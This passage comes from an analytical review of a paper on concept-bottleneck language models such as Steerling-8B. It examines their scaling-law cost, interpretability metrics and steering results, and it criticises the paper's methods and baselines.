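Probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.2 give 0.6. Besides predicting text, the model has to match these labels, keep the residual small and avoid repeating known information in the unknown part.

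The three parts always sum exactly to *h*, even if *k* and *u* are random, because *ε* is defined as whatever remains. The split is therefore informative only to the extent that the named concepts account for *h*. Madsen and colleagues encouraged this by randomly switching off some of the residual during training. They also tried removing the residual altogether, which left no way around the concepts, but this made the model noticeably less capable, so they kept it.

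### Whether the price stays fixed

To measure the price, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, on transformers of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Some predicted the next token in the usual way. Others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They then fitted the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute *C* to a power law:

loss = *a* × *C*^*α*

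| Type of model | *α* without concept layer | *α* with concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed offset and not a growing penalty. Taken literally, the fits even imply that each tenfold increase in compute would lower the concept models' loss by a further 2% or 4% relative to that of the ordinary models, until the concept models predicted better.

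Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation. The list of concepts was the same length at every model size, so the layer took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which put them at a disadvantage. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes up 4%. The steeper curves may show only the effect of this shrinking share. That is evidence against a performance penalty that grows rapidly with scale, but it does not establish that the penalty is constant.

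The paper refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the concept models in these fits differ by a factor of only 31. The range is wider only if it includes Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the fits. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted by a more flexible formula. That is a respectable forecast for such a large extrapolation, but it concerns the concept models' own trend, not how they differ from ordinary models.

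Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the result is respectable. But they also differed in training data and design, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the layer. A better comparison would be with the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer.

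Keeping the list of concepts fixed also makes the layer's parameter overhead look smaller at scale. The layer's size grows with the transformer's width times the number of concepts, while the transformer grows roughly with its width squared times its depth. The layer's share of the parameters would stop shrinking if the number of concepts had to grow in proportion to width times depth. A list of 33,732 concepts is already short compared with the 30 million features Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet.

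### Whether the larger models became clearer

Madsen and colleagues used four measures of interpretability:

- **Concept loss** is the error in predicting which named concepts occur in a passage.
- **Independence loss** measures the linear overlap between the known and unknown parts.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, known or unknown, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative.
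- **Known concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

All four measures improved with compute in both types of model. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, and alignment mainly with more training text. No single split of a compute budget between parameters and text was therefore best for every measure.

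The measures are weaker evidence of clarity than their names suggest. Concept contribution counts unknown concepts as explained. If named concepts contribute 1, unknown ones 7 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 89%, but a person can name the source of only 11%. Contributions that cancel each other can also inflate the measure. If the known part adds 5 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 91%, even though the residual accounts for the whole net score.

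Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If ten concepts were present on average and all were equally common, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,732 would have a loss of only about 0.0027.

The measures were also only partly predictable at the larger size. The table compares Steerling-8B with two forecasts from the smaller diffusion models, one based on compute alone and the other on parameters and training tokens separately.

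| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that independence loss was better than the first forecast. But it was much worse than the second forecast, which came from a formula that fitted the smaller models better.

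Independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to a schedule that masked too much of the text while the model was losing access to the correct concept labels. Further training brought the loss down to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 when they taught the model to follow instructions. A change in training can therefore increase the overlap between known and unknown concepts again, even if the model stays the same size.

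### The transformer beneath the concepts

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. If the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the layer might show that a concept for state capitals raised that answer's score. It can't show whether the model first identified Texas, because that would have happened in the transformer below. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

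A variable named for one concept can also encode another. In one example, a variable called "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation would still give its correct effect on the output, but the variable's name would mislead readers.

Steering is a more direct test of whether the model uses its concepts, and the concept layer alone did not make them reliable controls. Late in the main training run, the researchers added the directions for 72 concepts to the model's activations while it wrote. About a third of the concepts never activated in the concept layer at any strength they tried. Describing a concept in the prompt gave a better balance between expressing it and writing well. After the researchers trained the model to respond to steering, its combined score for these two qualities rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what prompting had achieved before that training.

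Guide Labs builds these models, offers Steerling-8B through its own product and devised this set of measures, so independent tests would be especially valuable. The most useful test would be to freeze an ordinary model, train the same concept layer on its final activations and repeat the measurements at every size. The known part of the layer is much like a set of linear probes, and probes often score better on larger models even when those models weren't trained to be interpretable. If the frozen models improved as much with scale, training for interpretability would not explain the trend, but if only the jointly trained models improved, the case that developers can change the trend would be much stronger.
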